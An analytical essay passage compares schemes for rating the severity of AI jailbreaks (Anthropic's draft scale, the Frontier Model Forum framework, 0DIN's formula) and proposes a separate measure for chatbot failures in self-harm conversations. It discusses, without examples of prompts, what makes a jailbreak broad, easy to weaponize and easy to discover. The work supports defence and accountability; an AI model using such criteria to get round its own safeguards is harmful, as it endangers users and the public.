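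Breadth (*B*) measures how many kinds of target or task the technique works on, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. Ease of weaponization (*W*) measures how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability (*D*) measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the highest score, and a technique scores 0 if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

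If *G* is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, or "Informational". Otherwise the grader adds the scores:

total = *G* + *B* + *W* + *D*

The total determines a provisional level, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, or "Critical". Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each step meant four times the risk, for example, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a CJS-1.

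Adding the scores lets a high mark on one axis make up for a low mark on another. Suppose one jailbreak offers slightly more help than existing tools but is fairly broad, easy to use and easy to find. It scores 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7. Another gives expert-level help with a few tasks, takes skill to use, and is known only to a trusted researcher. It scores 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. A developer might sensibly fix the second jailbreak first, despite its lower total.

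A grader can correct for this by raising the final level above the provisional one. Anthropic lists three possible reasons to do so: the jailbreak produced something severe in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; no fix is likely soon; or the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another unfixed one. The grader can never lower the level, because Anthropic says the scoring rules may underestimate the real risk. This also prevents a company from arguing down a high result afterwards, although a company that grades its own model still chooses the four scores that produce the result.

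Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have helped an attacker a great deal. Because every scanner now detects Log4Shell, a jailbreak that produces essentially the same output today has a capability gain of 0 and drops to CJS-0.

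A score can also rise over time. If a confidential technique leaks, its discoverability increases, so graders have to date each rating and revise it as circumstances change.

On this scale, the dispute over Fable 5 was mainly about capability gain. If Anthropic's tests captured everything the technique could do, the gain was close to 0 and the other axes hardly mattered. If the technique could reach Mythos-level abilities, the gain might have been 4. With an agreed scale, both sides could have identified the test that would settle this. But Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute and made the comparison that most favoured its own case decisive. The comparison is still sensible, but the government might have chosen different axes.

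The choice of baseline can also weaken companies' incentive to fix jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic counts weaker AI models among the tools attackers already have, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found large differences in how well companies protect their models. When one company leaves a capable model poorly protected, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a rival's model scores lower. The lower score may accurately reflect what the jailbreak adds, but two companies with the same weakness can each cite the other's model as a reason not to hurry.

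### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Like Anthropic's draft, it covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It groups its four axes into severity and likelihood, and scores each from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two ends of each axis:

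| Axis | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | The model performs about as well as one with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a skilled person to guide it | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
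| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure to find | Anyone can look it up |

The framework combines the results into a rating from low to critical, with capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A jailbreak that adds nothing therefore can't get a high rating merely because it is famous and easy to use, and one that adds a great deal should not get a low rating merely because it is hard to find. This would avoid the problem in Anthropic's draft, where simply adding the scores ranked the jailbreak with less dangerous results higher.

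Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps flood a website with traffic until the site goes down. Criminals already sell this service, so the capability gain is 0 unless the model helps an attacker do it better. The Forum stresses that a score of 0 doesn't mean the jailbreak is harmless. The developer should still deal with it through its usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

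The top of the capability axis seems less clear. A jailbreak could remove every safeguard from a small, weak model and still give an attacker nothing new. It would score 3 when compared with the same model without safeguards, but 0 when compared with other tools. The Forum's emphasis on existing tools suggests that the score should be 0, and its planned trials could settle cases like this.

A 3 for scope also doesn't make a jailbreak universal in FAR.AI's sense, because a technique could work in two unrelated kinds of operation and still fail on most requests. A buyer comparing a Forum rating with a FAR.AI result would therefore need to know which definition each is based on.

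The Forum is accepting comments on the framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. Tom's Hardware describes the framework as strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but nobody has confirmed that it helped write the framework.

Raters can also measure something other than uplift. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out an earlier score based on how widely a technique works and how fully the models comply:

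score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*)

Here *V* is the share of companies affected, *M* the share of models, *R* the share of subjects the technique can be adapted to, and *F* how closely the outputs match the prohibited content. In 0DIN's example, a technique that works on three of five companies' products, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95 out of 10. The fidelity tests measure how much prohibited content a model produces on subjects such as illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*).

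The two approaches can give the same jailbreak different ratings. If a technique works on every company's models, 0DIN's score goes up because more products are affected. On Anthropic's scale, the capability gain from any one model may go down, because the attacker can get the same help from the others. 0DIN's measure is more useful for deciding which companies to notify, and Anthropic's for deciding whether one model should stay available.

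### Who grades, and what the grade leaves out

Resilient Cyber argues that a scale maintained by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility, much as ratings of software flaws would if vendors controlled the ratings for their own products. The article recommends moving the work to an independent body, ideally OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. OWASP is already developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities that covers more than jailbreaks. The article's author is a founding member of the AIVSS project and so has an interest in its success, but the objection is sound. FAR.AI similarly complains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that AI companies have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with their previous one.

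The Fable 5 case shows how hard it can be to find a neutral grader. Anthropic had a product to protect, and Amazon, the source of the report, was an investor in the company. CAISI has the expertise to test safeguards, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. An outside body could do better if it had access to the evidence and the affected model, and neither the company nor the government could overrule its findings.

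Resilient Cyber also objects to the model for these scales, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A CVSS score measures a flaw's severity, but not whether anyone is exploiting it, whether attackers can reach the affected system, or how much that system matters to its owner. The article cites research finding that fixing flaws by CVSS score alone did no better than picking them at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced score-based deadlines for federal agencies with a decision method called SSVC, which considers the circumstances of each flaw.

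Jailbreak ratings could repeat this mistake. The same technique might make a customer-service chatbot write something offensive, or make an agent with control of a company's servers shut them down. Kumari reports that Microsoft thinks severity should depend on consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than on the technique alone. A developer can't know how every customer will use its model, so customers would have to adjust the rating for their own systems. Resilient Cyber notes that most organisations never did this with CVSS.

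Neither scale has an axis for actual use by attackers. Good evidence that a hostile group was using the Fable 5 jailbreak would have given the government a stronger reason to act urgently than a high score for discoverability. Anthropic's draft leaves room for such evidence because the grader can raise the level. The company also says it will begin deploying mitigations at once for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids. A separate field for known use would be better because it would show readers whether the rating was based on evidence of attacks or on a judgement of what might happen.

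### Advice that harms one person

Schoene and Canca's self-harm tests show that these scales can overlook serious harm. If the dangerous information a chatbot gave in those tests is already public, a grader using either scale would give the failure 0 for capability gain, even though the reply could contribute to someone's death. On Anthropic's scale, scoring would stop there, with a rating of "Informational".

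Neither organisation claims to measure this. Both scales cover cyber jailbreaks, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous AI systems. But adding a self-harm category to either scale wouldn't be enough, because uplift is the wrong measure for this kind of harm.

Uplift measures how much the model helps compared with other tools. This makes sense for a determined attacker, who will probably use the next best tool if the model refuses. But a person in crisis may not look elsewhere, and delay can avert impulsive harm, so a refusal can protect them even when the information is easy to find elsewhere. A chatbot can also do harm without giving any information, for instance by agreeing that a person's situation is hopeless.

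A better comparison would be between the reply the person received and a supportive one:

added risk = P(harm after this reply) − P(harm after a supportive reply)

A grader would have to rely on clinicians' judgement to measure this, perhaps with criteria like those in *DistressBench*, because it would be unethical to test dangerous replies on people in crisis.

The other axes would need to change too. Both scales ask how easily an attacker could find and use a technique, but a person in distress may get past a safeguard without trying to, simply by changing the subject. What matters is how often the failure happens in ordinary conversations. If a million people a year told a chatbot that they were at risk, and its protection failed for one in a thousand, a thousand people would receive a dangerous reply. Each case might involve only one person, but the total would still be large. A scale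 for this kind of harm might therefore replace the attacker's questions with these:

| The cyber scales ask | A scale for harm to a user could ask |
|---|---|
| What can an attacker do beyond existing tools? | How serious and how permanent is the harm that the reply could contribute to? |
| How many kinds of attack does the technique help with? | How many users are likely to have such a conversation? |
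| How much skill does the attack take? | Could a user get the reply without meaning to get round a safeguard? |
| How easily can an attacker find the technique? | Had the user already given signs of being at risk, and did the model respond to them? |

Dropping uplift everywhere would be a mistake. Without it, a developer might rate a model as seriously dangerous for repeating a textbook's account of a computer virus, and block a lot of useful work to prevent very little harm. Uplift is still a good measure when the concern is a capable person who means to hurt others, but it becomes misleading when the person asking is the one at risk.

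Developers could keep two separate ratings, with security specialists grading one and clinicians the other. A single scale would force graders to decide how many individual tragedies equal an attack on a power grid, but a company can see that both problems need urgent repair without making that comparison. The Forum's advice to use ordinary policies for jailbreaks that score 0 is reasonable if those policies come with enough staff and firm deadlines. Otherwise, developers might not fix a failure that endangers a user until they had fixed every cyber jailbreak with a higher score.
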